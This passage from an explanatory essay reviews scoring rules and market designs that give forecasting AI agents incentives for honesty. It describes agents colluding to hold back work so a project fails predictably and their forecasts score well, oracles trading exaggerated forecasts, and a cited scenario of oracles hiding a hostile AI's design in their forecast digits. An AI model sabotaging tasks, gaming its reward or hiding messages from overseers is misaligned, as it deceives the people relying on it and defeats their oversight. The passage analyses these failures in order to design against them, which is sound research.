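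Adding traders who have no vote changes less. Those who trade before Alice only change the price at which she starts, and those who trade after Bob affect neither of them, since a trader's profit doesn't depend on later prices. Traders who come between Alice and Bob make the problem harder. Chakraborty simulated a market with ten of them and found that Alice and Bob each earned at least as much when both followed the two-player strategies as when either was truthful. He compared only some of the possible strategies, so this doesn't establish an equilibrium.

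*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) describes a market with any number of traders, some of whom are *arbiters* who vote on what happened. The market pays each arbiter when its vote matches that of another arbiter chosen at random, which is meant to make honest voting worthwhile. This technique, called *peer prediction*, works because an arbiter who saw the event happen expects others to have seen it too.

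The payment must outweigh what the arbiter could gain on its bets by lying. With ten arbiters, one false vote changes the value of each share by $0.10, so an arbiter holding 100 shares could gain $10. If an arbiter who saw the event would put the chance that another saw it 80 percentage points higher than if it hadn't, the matching payments must be on a scale of at least $25. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total cost, because each has less influence but also receives a smaller share of the money. Freeman and colleagues calculate that a trading fee of about 5% could cover the payments in plausible markets, provided that no arbiter accounts for too much of the trading.

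They concede that the arbiters might coordinate on uninformative votes that earn them more. Their method also needs a fact that the arbiters observe separately. In the two-agent project, the agents' "votes" are the work itself, which the principal can't see. A payment for matching would reward two idle agents as much as two working ones.

Designers of current prediction markets face a similar conflict when they let stakeholders vote on outcomes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) makes it a security requirement that the stake needed to control the vote be at least as large as the potential gain from controlling it.

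### A market without a subsidy

Alice and Bob can both profit because someone else funds the market. An earlier paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), studies a market in which employees bet against each other on whether a company project will finish on time. Optimists bet on success and work to make it happen, while pessimists bet on failure and work against the project. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of that work is wasted. With two equally risk-averse traders, any net effect favors the less likely result, because the trader whose belief is closer to 1/2 can change the probability more with the same effort. The betting therefore makes the result harder to predict, whereas a subsidized market makes it easier. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders take the price as given and start with different beliefs, so their model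 doesn't show what agents with the same beliefs would do. But with no subsidy to share, one trader's winnings are another's losses, so the traders have no common interest in a predictable result.

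## The case for zero-sum scoring

A principal can create the same conflict of interest without a market by collecting the agents' forecasts and rewarding each agent for how much more accurate its forecast is than the others'.

### Paying for relative accuracy

Under *zero-sum scoring*, each agent receives its own score minus the average score of the other agents. If there are n agents, and s(p) is the score of a forecast p under a strictly proper rule such as Brier's, agent i receives

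s(pᵢ) − (sum of the other agents' scores) / (n − 1).

The payments always sum to zero, because the amount an agent's score adds to its own payment is subtracted from the other agents' payments.

The formula predates its use for AI agents. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, designed it for competing forecasters and suggested it for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, points out that the organizer can fix the size of the forecasters' shared pool of money in advance, including at zero. Hudson applied the formula to forecasters that can influence the result.

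With the Brier score, simple algebra shows why it helps. The expected score, as before, is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², where q is the true probability. If two agents report p₁ and p₂, subtracting one score from the other leaves the first agent with

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which made predictable outcomes attractive under individual scoring, is the same for both agents, so it cancels. The first agent can't change p₂, so it still does best by reporting q. If both agents forecast accurately, both receive 0, whether the project has an even chance of success or is certain to fail.

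The same holds for larger groups. If success has probability 0.70 and three agents report 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, their expected scores are 0.05, 0.035 and −0.085. Other strictly proper rules also work, since a more predictable result raises every accurate agent's score by the same amount.

Hudson's general version allows an extra payment to each agent that depends only on what the others report. An agent can't influence its own extra payment, so its individual incentives don't change. But a group that chose its reports together could raise its total payment. A principal worried about collusion should therefore set the extra payment to zero, as Hudson does, or make it a fixed fee.

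### A principal who acts on the forecasts

Hudson developed the design for a different problem from the one in the two-agent project. In Hudson's problem, the principal chooses an action, and the agents influence the result only through that choice.

In one of Hudson's examples, a hospital gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk of death without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If a forecaster reports exactly 70%, the hospital withholds the care and the risk is 90%. The forecast is 20 percentage points too low, but it scores 0.87 on the Brier scale, and no other forecast scores higher. A forecast above 70% would trigger the care and so be much too high.

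The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, and then choose the treatment. Neither forecast can change the event it describes, because each one takes the treatment as given. But the hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses. A forecaster can therefore falsely claim that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, the forecaster's honest 90% forecast for patients without it is accurate, and the forecaster scores 0.91 instead of the 0.84 it would get if both forecasts were honest.

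Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is general. In their example, which Hudson repeats, action A succeeds with probability 50% and action B with probability 25%. The principal wants success and takes whichever action has the better forecast. The forecaster receives a log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
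|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | A | −0.693 | 0.75 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | B | −0.562 | 0.8125 |

The forecaster does better by lying about A, and the principal never finds out, because it never tries A. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help as long as the rule treats success and failure alike. Every strictly proper rule of this kind gives its lowest expected score to an honest forecast of 50%, so the forecaster would always prefer the principal to take B.

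Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem for a principal who relies on one forecaster and always takes the action that looks best. A rule that gave higher scores for good outcomes could solve it, but the principal would then have to decide how much each outcome was worth. Hudson wants to avoid this because people find it very hard to specify their values completely. With zero-sum scoring, the principal only has to decide which forecast it prefers.

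### Two forecasters and an optimistic principal

Suppose at least two agents know the true probabilities for every action, and the principal uses zero-sum scoring on the forecasts for the action it takes. If the agents disagree about an action, the principal believes the more favorable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's main theorem is that in every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would have chosen if it had known the truth, and every agent forecasts that action honestly. There is always an equilibrium in which every agent forecasts all the actions honestly. The proof has three steps, illustrated here with two agents, the Brier score and the example above.

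1. An agent that tells the truth about every action can't be less accurate than the others, whichever action the principal takes. It can therefore guarantee itself an expected payment of at least 0. In equilibrium every agent must expect at least this much, and since the payments sum to zero, each must expect exactly 0.

2. Suppose the principal takes B because one agent gave it a 60% chance of success. The other agent can report the true 25% without changing the decision, because the principal will still believe the 60%. It would then expect (0.60 − 0.25)² = 0.1225. Since no agent can expect more than 0 in equilibrium, the original reports were not an equilibrium.

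3. Suppose one agent gives A only a 20% chance. The other can report the true 50%. The principal will believe this forecast and take A, since the previous step rules out any forecast that makes B look better than 50%. The honest agent would expect (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.09, so these reports were not an equilibrium either.

The only possibility left is that the principal takes A and both agents report 50% for it.

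The principal's optimism matters in the last step. If the principal believed the less favorable forecast for each action, both agents could report 20% for A and 25% for B, and the principal would take B. Each agent would receive 0, and an agent that corrected its forecast for A would gain nothing, because the principal would still believe the other agent's 20%. The principal would take the worse action even though neither agent benefited from the lie.

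If an agent's overly optimistic forecast makes a bad action look best, the principal will try that action, and the agent's rival can then profit from the exaggeration.

#### Averaging the forecasts

Hudson acknowledges that when agents disagree, a principal may not want to ignore the less favorable forecasts. With two agents, it can use the average forecast for each action, provided that it ranks uncertain prospects as an expected-value maximizer would. The theorem for an optimistic principal requires only that the principal can rank any two forecasts and that its rankings contain no cycles.

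Averaging can fail in larger groups. Suppose six agents all report 0% for A and 25% for B. One agent alone could raise the average for A to at most 17% and lower the average for B to no less than 21%. The principal would still take B, so the agent has no reason to correct the lie.

Five of the six could fix this by telling the truth together, so in this case the agents' ability to collude protects the principal. The average for A would rise to about 42%, the principal would take A, and the five would each expect to gain 0.05 from the sixth. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson proves that averaging works for groups of any size if we consider only strong equilibria.

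#### Forecasts for the other actions

The main theorem guarantees honesty only about the action the principal takes. The agents have no reason to lie about the other actions, but small lies don't lower their scores. Large lies about an action can be risky, because a rival may be able to get the principal to take that action and expose the error.

To get the principal to take B, the rival would have to forecast a success rate above 50%, which is more than 25 points too high. Under the Brier score, the rival gains from this only if the first agent's forecast is even further from the truth, so an agent could report anything from 0% to 50% for B in equilibrium. The log score penalizes confident errors more severely, so the rival could gain if the first agent's forecast for B were below about 8%.

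Hudson also describes a decision rule that makes honesty about every action strictly better than lying. The principal takes an action on which the agents disagree whenever there is one. If all of them tell the same lie about B, any one of them can report the truth, cause the principal to try B and profit from the others' error. In equilibrium they therefore agree on the truth about everything, and the principal takes the best action. But this depends on the agents making no mistakes. A tiny error in one forecast could cause the principal to take a terrible action simply because the agents disagreed about it. (A principal who is willing to choose partly at random has safer ways to get honest forecasts for several actions, which the next section covers.)

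#### Long lists of actions

Conditional forecasts prevent manipulation only if the principal describes its options in enough detail. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant without saying what they would order there. A forecaster could still influence the order, for example by steering the diner toward a cheap dish.

More detail means more actions, but the principal can find the best one without comparing them all one by one. It can divide the list in half, ask the agents what would happen if it continued with each half, keep the better half and repeat. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. The agents can work out which action the principal would eventually choose from each half, so their forecast for a half is a forecast for its best action.

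Hudson shows that one comparison can be enough. The principal first asks an agent to predict which action the principal will choose, and scores that prediction individually in the ordinary way. The principal then uses zero-sum scoring to compare the predicted action with all the others as a group.

### Whether another formula would work

Hudson also proves that zero-sum scoring is the only solution of its kind, but the conditions for this result differ between the two versions of the paper.

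The 2025 conference version considers rules that treat all outcomes, actions and agents alike, and sets two requirements. The principal must take the best action in every equilibrium. Each agent must also do strictly better by forecasting the principal's chosen action honestly, whatever that action is and whatever the other agents report. A rule that can meet both requirements for any consistent preferences the principal might have must be the zero-sum formula, possibly with the extra payment described above.

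The December 2024 version leaves out the requirement of strict honesty for each action and covers only what happens in equilibrium, which makes its claim too strong. Suppose the principal uses the zero-sum formula for two agents but doubles both payments whenever their forecasts for the chosen action differ by more than 50 points. The three-step proof still works, because doubling a payment can't turn a gain into a loss. But suppose one agent knows the true probability is 69% and expects the other to report 20%. It would earn 0.240 by reporting 69% and 0.479 by reporting 71%, so it prefers to lie. This situation never arises in equilibrium, so the modified rule meets the weaker requirements even though it isn't the zero-sum formula.

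Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create incentives for honesty by accident, so they will have to build in zero-sum scoring. This applies to developers who want a rule that treats all outcomes alike, while those willing to give higher scores for some outcomes than for others have further options.

### When the forecast itself changes the result

Sometimes there is no list of actions to choose from. A newspaper may publish a forecast, and its readers react however they like. The principal can also use zero-sum scoring here, but it gives much less protection.

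Suppose one agent makes a forecast that everyone can see. The other agents then report to the principal, who keeps their forecasts hidden until the event is over. The published forecast leads to some true probability q, which the other agents know and report. With the Brier score, the first agent then receives minus the square of its own error. It does best by choosing a self-fulfilling forecast, if one exists, because its error is then zero. The others report the same number, and everyone receives 0.

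In the earlier example of a coin whose bias responds to the forecast, individual scoring rewarded an inaccurate forecast of about 0.83 more than an accurate one of 0.75. Under zero-sum scoring, the first agent would lose nothing by reporting 0.75 but about 0.004 by reporting 0.83, because the other agents would then report the true probability of 0.77.

The first agent also has no preference among self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, individual scoring gave higher scores to the self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90% than to the one of 60%, but all three score 0 under zero-sum scoring.

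The agent therefore has no reason to cause or prevent a bank run. If it happens to publish 90%, the bank probably collapses, but every agent has still forecast accurately and receives the same payment as if the bank had survived. The principal can't correct this by choosing the forecast it prefers, because it sees only one.

A self-fulfilling forecast may also not exist. One must exist if the probability of the event changes continuously with the forecast, but the hospital's treatment changes abruptly at 70%. If the hospital published a single forecast and used zero-sum scoring, the first agent would still report 70%, and the patients would still go without the extra care. The agent would expect to lose 0.04, but it would expect to lose more with any other forecast.

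It also matters that the agents know in advance whose forecast the principal will publish. Suppose two agents report simultaneously and the principal then publishes one of their forecasts at random. Suppose also that 60% is self-fulfilling, but that a forecast of 70% would raise the true probability to 80%. If one agent reports 60%, the other can gain by reporting 70%:

- If the principal publishes the 70% forecast, the true probability is 80%. The agent that reported 70% is off by 10 points and its rival by 20, so it gains 0.03.
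- If the principal publishes the 60% forecast, the true probability is 60%. The agent that reported 70% loses 0.01.

If both agents report 60%, one of them can gain 0.01 on average by deviating, so this isn't an equilibrium. An agent can gain by making its own forecast wrong if this makes its rival's even more wrong.

### What the agents gain by coordinating

In the two-agent project, zero-sum scoring pays the agents a total of 0 whether they both work or both hold back, instead of 1.58 if they work and 2 if they hold back. They therefore earn nothing by agreeing to let the project fail and forecasting the failure. Alice and Bob's scheme would also lose its appeal, since they would have no subsidy to share.

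This doesn't depend on Hudson's theorems, because the agents' total score is zero whatever they believe and however they influence the result. Chun and Shachter showed that smaller coalitions can still gain. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues offer a rule that prevents coalitions from guaranteeing themselves more by misreporting, as long as the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. But agents that had made failure certain would want to report exactly 0.

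Hudson's theorems need stronger assumptions. The agents must care only about their payments and share the same beliefs about what each action would lead to. In the conference paper, they all know the true probabilities. Copies of a single model might nearly meet the second condition. If one agent knew nothing and always reported 50%, a better-informed rival could earn (q − 0.5)² and would again prefer an extreme result.

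The main theorem also requires that the agents influence the result only through their reports, and only by changing which action the principal takes. The two-agent project doesn't meet this condition, because each agent also decides whether to work. An agent that secretly chose not to work could change the result after its partner had settled on a forecast, and then profit from the partner's error.

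## The case for randomized scoring and choice

Zero-sum scoring cancels the agents' common interest in a predictable result. A principal can also try to weaken that interest by choosing at random which agents it scores, which action it takes, whether anyone sees the forecasts, or whose forecast it publishes. Only randomizing which agents it scores can give the agents in the two-agent project a new reason to work.

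### Who is scored

Suppose the principal uses individual scoring but gives each forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being scored. If it waits until the agents have acted to draw which forecasts to score, each agent's expected payment is 0.1 when both hold back and 0.079 when both work, a tenth of the old payments. Risk-neutral agents, which care only about their average payment, therefore behave as before.

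Making the draw earlier can matter. Suppose each agent learns before acting whether the principal will score it, but not whether its partner will be scored. An unscored agent gains nothing from a predictable result, so assume that it does the work.

Let r be the chance that the partner is scored, and suppose that scored agents hold back. The partner then works with probability 1 − r. As before, a scored agent does better by working only if that probability is above 13/14, so r must be below 1/14.

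| Chance that the partner is scored | Expected score from working | Expected score from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.751 | 0.856 |
| 1/10 | 0.777 | 0.784 |
| 1/14 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 1/20 | 0.783 | 0.778 |
| 0 | 0.790 | 0.7725 |

The lottery works only by making each agent confident enough that its partner is working. Chakraborty and Das's market needed similar odds, and in one example Bob had to stay out more than 95.4% of the time. If the principal draws separately for each agent, with a 1/14 chance of scoring that agent's forecast, it scores no forecasts in about 86% of projects.

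The principal can do much better by linking the draws, because an agent's choice to work or hold back depends on how likely its partner is to be scored when it is. The principal can pick exactly one agent to score on each project and tell both agents the rule. The scored agent then knows that its partner won't be scored, and it expects 0.79 from working and 0.7725 from holding back. Both agents therefore work, and the principal gets one properly scored forecast per project.

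The weak point is the assumption that unscored agents work reliably. If they work only 90% of the time, a scored agent does better by holding back, no matter how rarely the principal scores its partner. The lottery also fails if the program needs both halves to run, because the scored agent can then guarantee failure by itself and get a score of 1.

### Which action the principal takes

As in the hospital example, a principal can check only the forecast for the action it takes. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. Experts take turns forecasting each developer's chances under a market scoring rule.

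Suppose the current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and the next expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she hasn't changed the forecast for B. If she reports 70% for A but falsely lowers B to 65%, the manager hires A. She then expects to earn 0.01 on the Brier scale for correcting A's forecast, and nobody checks what she said about B.

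Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every action some probability of being chosen and dividing the score by that probability. If the manager hires the less promising developer 1% of the time, they multiply the score in those cases by 100. The probability and the multiplier cancel, so an expert's average payment is the sum of her scores for all the actions, whichever one the manager favors.

| | Expected from A | Expected from B | Total |
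|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (A 70%, B 80%) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lie about B (A 70%, B 65%) | 0.01 | −0.0225 | −0.0125 |

In the second row the manager hires B only 1% of the time, but the expert's loss in those cases is 2.25 instead of 0.0225.

A scoring rule can make honest reporting strictly best only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the manager will never take. No payment can depend on what happens after that action, so no rule can make each expert strictly prefer her own honest report to the other's. This holds even for rules that account for the probability of each action.

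The less likely the manager is to choose an action, the more the manager may owe after choosing it. Suppose the market for A opened at 50% and closed at 70%. The manager could owe at most 0.16 for the forecasts about A, before dividing by the probability of hiring A. To stay within a budget of 5, the manager must hire A with a probability of at least 0.16/5, or 3.2%. As the minimum probability approaches zero, the worst-case payment grows without limit.

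The guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time. An expert who can trade again later might mislead the others first and then profit from correcting them. The guarantee also requires the manager to go through with the draw. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to do so is not credible, because a manager who has just learned that B is faster will not want to hire A. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training a model on very rare actions takes an enormous amount of data.

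Agents that also do the work pose a more basic problem. Suppose the principal is choosing between two program designs, and the agents in the two-agent project would build whichever one it picked, with the usual chances of success. Each agent's expected payment is the sum of its scores for the two designs. That sum is 1.58 if both agents would work on whichever design is picked, and 2 if both would hold back. The agents no longer care which design the principal picks, but they still prefer that it fail.

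#### Randomizing only over acceptable actions

Under zero-sum scoring, accurate forecasters already have no stake in which action the principal takes, so the lottery only has to create a chance of catching a false forecast. The principal doesn't need to multiply any scores, and it can exclude from the lottery any action it would never want to take.

Hudson wants honest forecasts for untaken actions partly for use in training. A developer may want to reward a model for proposing good actions, but can try only one action at a time in the real world and must judge the others by their forecasts.

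Suppose action A has a 50% chance of success, B has 25% and C has 1%, and failure under C would be a disaster. Two agents know these figures, and each gives the principal a forecast for every action. The principal believes the higher forecast for each one. It takes the action it believes is most likely to succeed 95% of the time, and divides the other 5% among any other actions it believes have at least a 20% chance of success.

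If both agents reported 10% for B, the principal would rule it out. But one agent could report the true 25%, which would put B back in the draw. That agent would be right about B while its partner was off by 15 points, so it would gain 0.05 × 0.15², or about 0.001, on average. Even this small gain means the shared lie isn't an equilibrium. The agents could still report 0% or 15% for C, since an agent would have to exaggerate C's chances even more to get the principal to try it. These misreports do no harm, because the principal only needs to know that C is unacceptable. Chen and colleagues' method would require the principal to take C sometimes.

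Hudson proves that this works whenever an optimistic principal's way of randomizing meets two conditions. First, making one action look worse must not rule out a different one. Second, if an agent makes several actions look better and any of them was in the draw before, at least one of them must stay in it. In equilibrium, the agents then forecast every action in the draw honestly. If, in addition, forecasts for an action the principal rules out anyway don't affect how it chooses among the rest, the principal gives each action the same probability as it would if it knew the truth. As with Hudson's main theorem, the agents must know the true probabilities and influence the result only through the principal's choice.

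#### Choosing whom to believe

The principal can also randomize over agents instead of actions. Under Hudson's *random-max* rule, it picks an agent at random, accepts all of that agent's forecasts, and takes the action that looks best according to them.

This removes the need for optimism. Suppose both agents understate A as 20% and report 25% for B, so the principal takes B. If one agent corrects A to 50%, there is a one-half chance that the principal believes that agent and takes A, and the agent then gains 0.09 from its partner's error. If the principal believes the partner instead, it takes B and neither agent gains, because both were right about B. The correction therefore gains the agent 0.045 on average. In equilibrium the agents agree about the best action, so the principal takes it whichever agent it draws.

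Hudson offers another version for principals who don't want to ignore all but one agent. The principal usually averages all the forecasts but occasionally leaves out one agent, chosen at random. Hudson states that this works for a group of any size, but leaving out only one agent at a time doesn't fix the earlier example of six agents who all report 0% for A and 25% for B. With one of the others left out, an agent that wanted the principal to take A could at best produce a tie at 20% each, and only by reporting 100% for A. That is as far from the true 50% as the others' 0%, so the agent would gain nothing. The principal can fix this by occasionally relying on one random agent alone, because an honest agent then sometimes decides the action by itself and gains from the others' false reports.

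### Whether anyone sees the forecast

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers can still change the world when people read them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

1. The oracle submits a forecast.
2. With some small probability, an *erasure* occurs. The forecast stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the result and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
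3. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because it is scored only when nobody reads its forecast. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen in that case. Suppose the coin whose bias responds to forecasts has a 0.70 chance of heads when nobody publishes a forecast. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.70, instead of the 0.83 that individual scoring rewarded. Publishing 0.70 then raises the true chance to 0.74, so the forecast is honest but 0.04 too low.

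Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

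For some questions, people want to know what will happen if the forecast stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good forecast of a danger should help to prevent it. It also describes a version in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so the principal never has to discard a real answer.

In the original design, the principal must be able to learn the outcome even when the forecast is erased. If the principal asks whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast. The oracle also learns only from cases where its forecast was erased. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the design with ordinary training on a random sample of cases.

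#### Agents that act directly

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. The agents in the two-agent project affect the world by working or holding back, and hiding their forecasts doesn't change the effects of their work.

Suppose the principal hides both forecasts in 5% of projects and scores the agents only in those. If the agents don't know which projects these are, each expects a score of 0.05 when both hold back and 0.0395 when both work, so they still prefer failure. If they do know, they can hold back in just those projects and forecast 0%. They then get perfect scores and have no reason to be honest in the other projects, where the principal reads their forecasts without scoring them.

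#### Several oracles

Hiding one forecast at a time is not enough if other oracles' forecasts remain public. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against erasing one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the question, because the first may expect this and forecast a world in which people read the second answer.

Suppose two oracles forecast the coin, and the principal hides each forecast rarely and independently. When one oracle is scored, the other's forecast is almost always public and affects the coin. Each oracle's best forecast therefore depends on the other's, and they are in equilibrium when both report 0.75, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

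The oracles could do better still by both reporting 0.83. Each would make the coin more predictable for the other, and each would expect a score of 0.8167 when scored, up from 0.8125. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because an oracle that switched alone to an honest 0.77 would still benefit from the other's exaggeration and would expect 0.8211. The arrangement would be stable only between agents that expect their choices to match, as copies of one model might.

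Armstrong described a far more dangerous exchange in a 2019 post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Each of two oracles could hide the design of a hostile AI in the last digits of its forecast, and that AI would give the other oracle the maximum reward. The oracles wouldn't need to communicate if each reasoned that a similar oracle would do the same, which is what "acausal trade" means here. Armstrong added that whether the oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, what they are rewarded for and what precautions people take.

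One defense is to hide all the forecasts in the same draw, so that both oracles in the coin example would report 0.70. But one reply to Armstrong's post points out that a single oracle, or a single shared draw, is not enough unless the oracle is sure there are no others. An oracle that suspects others exist could still try to trade with them.

Another reply describes how the failure could occur without any trade. Suppose one oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself but with the other oracle still in it. If the other oracle's forecast leads people to build an AI that controls both prices and yields, that AI can make both forecasts come true. Each oracle is then only predicting what would happen in its own absence. The suggested fix is for each oracle to simulate a world in which every process that computes its answer, including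 the other oracle's model of it, gets a blank instead of the answer. That prevents the two simulations from supporting each other, but it requires the oracle to recognize all such processes.

These scenarios assume agents with far more ability than they would need to forecast a coin. Two agents can exchange exaggerated forecasts with much less, as long as both are scored and each one's forecasts affect the events the other is forecasting.

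### Whose forecast the principal publishes

A principal can publish one forecast and keep the others sealed instead of hiding them all. Under zero-sum scoring, choosing the published forecast at random can make a self-fulfilling forecast unstable, as in the earlier example, where an agent gains by switching from 60% to 70%.

Hudson proved that this problem is general, in a result left out of the paper on joint scoring rules. For any number of agents and any forecast except the one that gives every outcome the same probability, the world could respond to forecasts in a way that makes that forecast self-fulfilling but not an equilibrium.

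With the Brier score, we can calculate when this happens. Suppose n agents agree on a self-fulfilling forecast, and one of them changes its own by d. If the principal publishes the changed forecast, the true probability moves by e. The agent's expected payment is

d(2e − nd)/n.

The change is worthwhile if the true probability would move in the same direction as the forecast and more than n/2 times as far. With two agents, the true probability only has to move further than the forecast.

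The exception for equal probabilities gives no protection here. If 50% is self-fulfilling but publishing 60% would raise the true probability to 70%, one of two agents can gain 0.01 by switching from 50% to 60%.

In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-fulfilling, but random publication can stop them from being so. Suppose publishing 70% would make the chance of a run 75%, and publishing 40% would make it 35%.

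| Forecast both agents agree on | One agent switches to | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 0.030 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.005 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.025 |

If the principal had named the publisher in advance, all three forecasts would have been stable, including the one that probably ruins the bank. Random publication avoids that danger only because it takes away the agents' reason to agree on an accurate forecast.

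Larger groups are less vulnerable, because the principal is less likely to publish any one agent's forecast. With ten agents, a switch would benefit an agent only if the true probability moved more than five times as far as the forecast, and none of the switches in the table meets that condition. In the two-agent project, whose forecast the principal publishes makes no difference, because both agents have already decided whether to work by then.

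## The case for paying for the result or separating the roles

Zero-sum scoring is meant to make the agents indifferent to the result. But a principal who wants the project to succeed doesn't need indifferent agents. The principal can pay them for success on top of what they earn for their forecasts, or get forecasts from someone who does none of the work.

### Rules that never reward harm

Prediction markets can give people a reason to do damage. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage one, and a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) open *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* with these examples. In their model, agents can change the probabilities after they report. A rule is *principal-aligned* if no agent gains by making the result worse for the principal. The principal makes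 no decision. As *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes, it only observes what happened and pays. It has the same role in the two-agent project.

Shi and colleagues characterize all the proper scoring rules that have this property. For a yes-or-no event, an agent's report fixes what it will be paid after a success and after a failure. If failure pays more, the agent has a reason to cause one. A proper rule is therefore principal-aligned if success pays at least as much as failure, whatever the agent reported.

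The Brier score fails this test. An agent that reported p receives 1 − (1 − p)² after a success and 1 − p² after a failure, so failure pays more whenever p is below 1/2. If the principal adds a bonus B for success, success pays more than failure by

B − 1 + 2p.

This is smallest when the agent has reported 0. It then receives B after a success and 1 after a failure, so the rule is principal-aligned if B is at least 1.

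A bonus of this size also works against coalitions. If every member of a group receives at least as much after a success as after a failure, so does the group as a whole, however its members coordinate their reports.

### The bonus in the two-agent project

A smaller bonus can be enough when the agents have only a few options. With the bonus, an agent that forecasts accurately expects 1 − q(1 − q) + Bq. Raising the probability of success from a to b changes this by

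(b − a)(a + b + B − 1),

so the agent gains if B is greater than 1 − a − b.

| Change | Expected payment before | Expected payment after | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither works → both work | 1 | 0.79 + 0.70B | Above 0.21/0.70 = 0.30 |
| Neither works → one works | 1 | 0.7725 + 0.35B | Above 0.2275/0.35 = 0.65 |
| One works → both work | 0.7725 + 0.35B | 0.79 + 0.70B | None |

With a bonus of 0.40, the agents would rather both work than both hold back, because each expects a payoff of 1.07 instead of 1. But holding back together is still an equilibrium, because an agent that started working alone would expect only 0.9125. If the bonus is above 0.65, it is no longer an equilibrium, because each agent does better by working whatever its partner does.

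The bonus also reduces how much the agents need to trust each other. Without one, an agent works only if it is more than 93% sure that its partner will. A bonus of 0.30 lowers that threshold to 50%.

The less an agent's work can raise the chance of success, the larger the bonus must be. If the work could raise that chance only from 0 to 5%, the bonus would have to exceed 0.95. At B = 1, the expected payment is 1 + q², which always rises with the chance of success, q, so an agent never gains by making failure more likely. Damani and colleagues' reward for language models has the same form, apart from a constant.

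If the program needs both halves to run, mutual failure remains an equilibrium however large the bonus B is, because an agent whose partner holds back will fail even if it does its own half. With a very large bonus, though, the agents no longer have a reason to prefer that equilibrium.

These thresholds also assume that the agents have no other stake in the project. An agent that would gain 0.20 elsewhere if the project failed would need a bonus 0.20 larger. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* studies a related problem, in which a mayor will hold a ceremony in a banquet hall if she expects rain, and the hall belongs to a relative of the town's weather forecaster. The mayor can offset the forecaster's interest with her own payments, but she can do so exactly only if she knows how large it is. If she knows only bounds on its size, she can still limit how far the forecaster will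 distort the forecast.

### What alignment costs

With a bonus of 1, two agents that both work expect to receive a total of 2.98, compared with 1.58 without the bonus. The principal could charge each agent a fixed fee of 1, which would reduce the expected total to 0.98 without affecting the agents' choices. But if the fee were higher, an honest agent that knew the project would fail would expect to lose money by taking part.

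This gets worse with more agents. Shi and colleagues show that with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism costs, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned.

To compare costs fairly, we need to know how strongly each mechanism rewards an agent for thinking about its forecast. In a published correction to the paper, Shi and colleagues say that a rule *provides incentive c* if, for any fixed forecast an agent might submit without thinking, there is some true probability at which the honest forecast earns at least c more. The Brier score provides incentive 0.25, because an agent that always reports 50% loses 0.25 when the result is certain, and any other fixed forecast can lose more. A mechanism *guarantees* incentive c if it provides incentive c to each agent, whatever the others report.

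The yes-or-no case shows where the factor of n comes from. Suppose the mechanism is principal-aligned and no honest agent expects to lose by taking part.

1. An agent that reports 0 must receive at least 0 after a failure, since otherwise an honest agent that knew the project would fail would expect a loss.
2. Because the rule is aligned, the agent must receive at least as much after a success, even though its forecast was completely wrong.
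3. An honest forecast has its largest advantage over a report of 0 when success is certain, so it must then earn at least c more. Each agent therefore receives at least c, and the principal pays at least nc.

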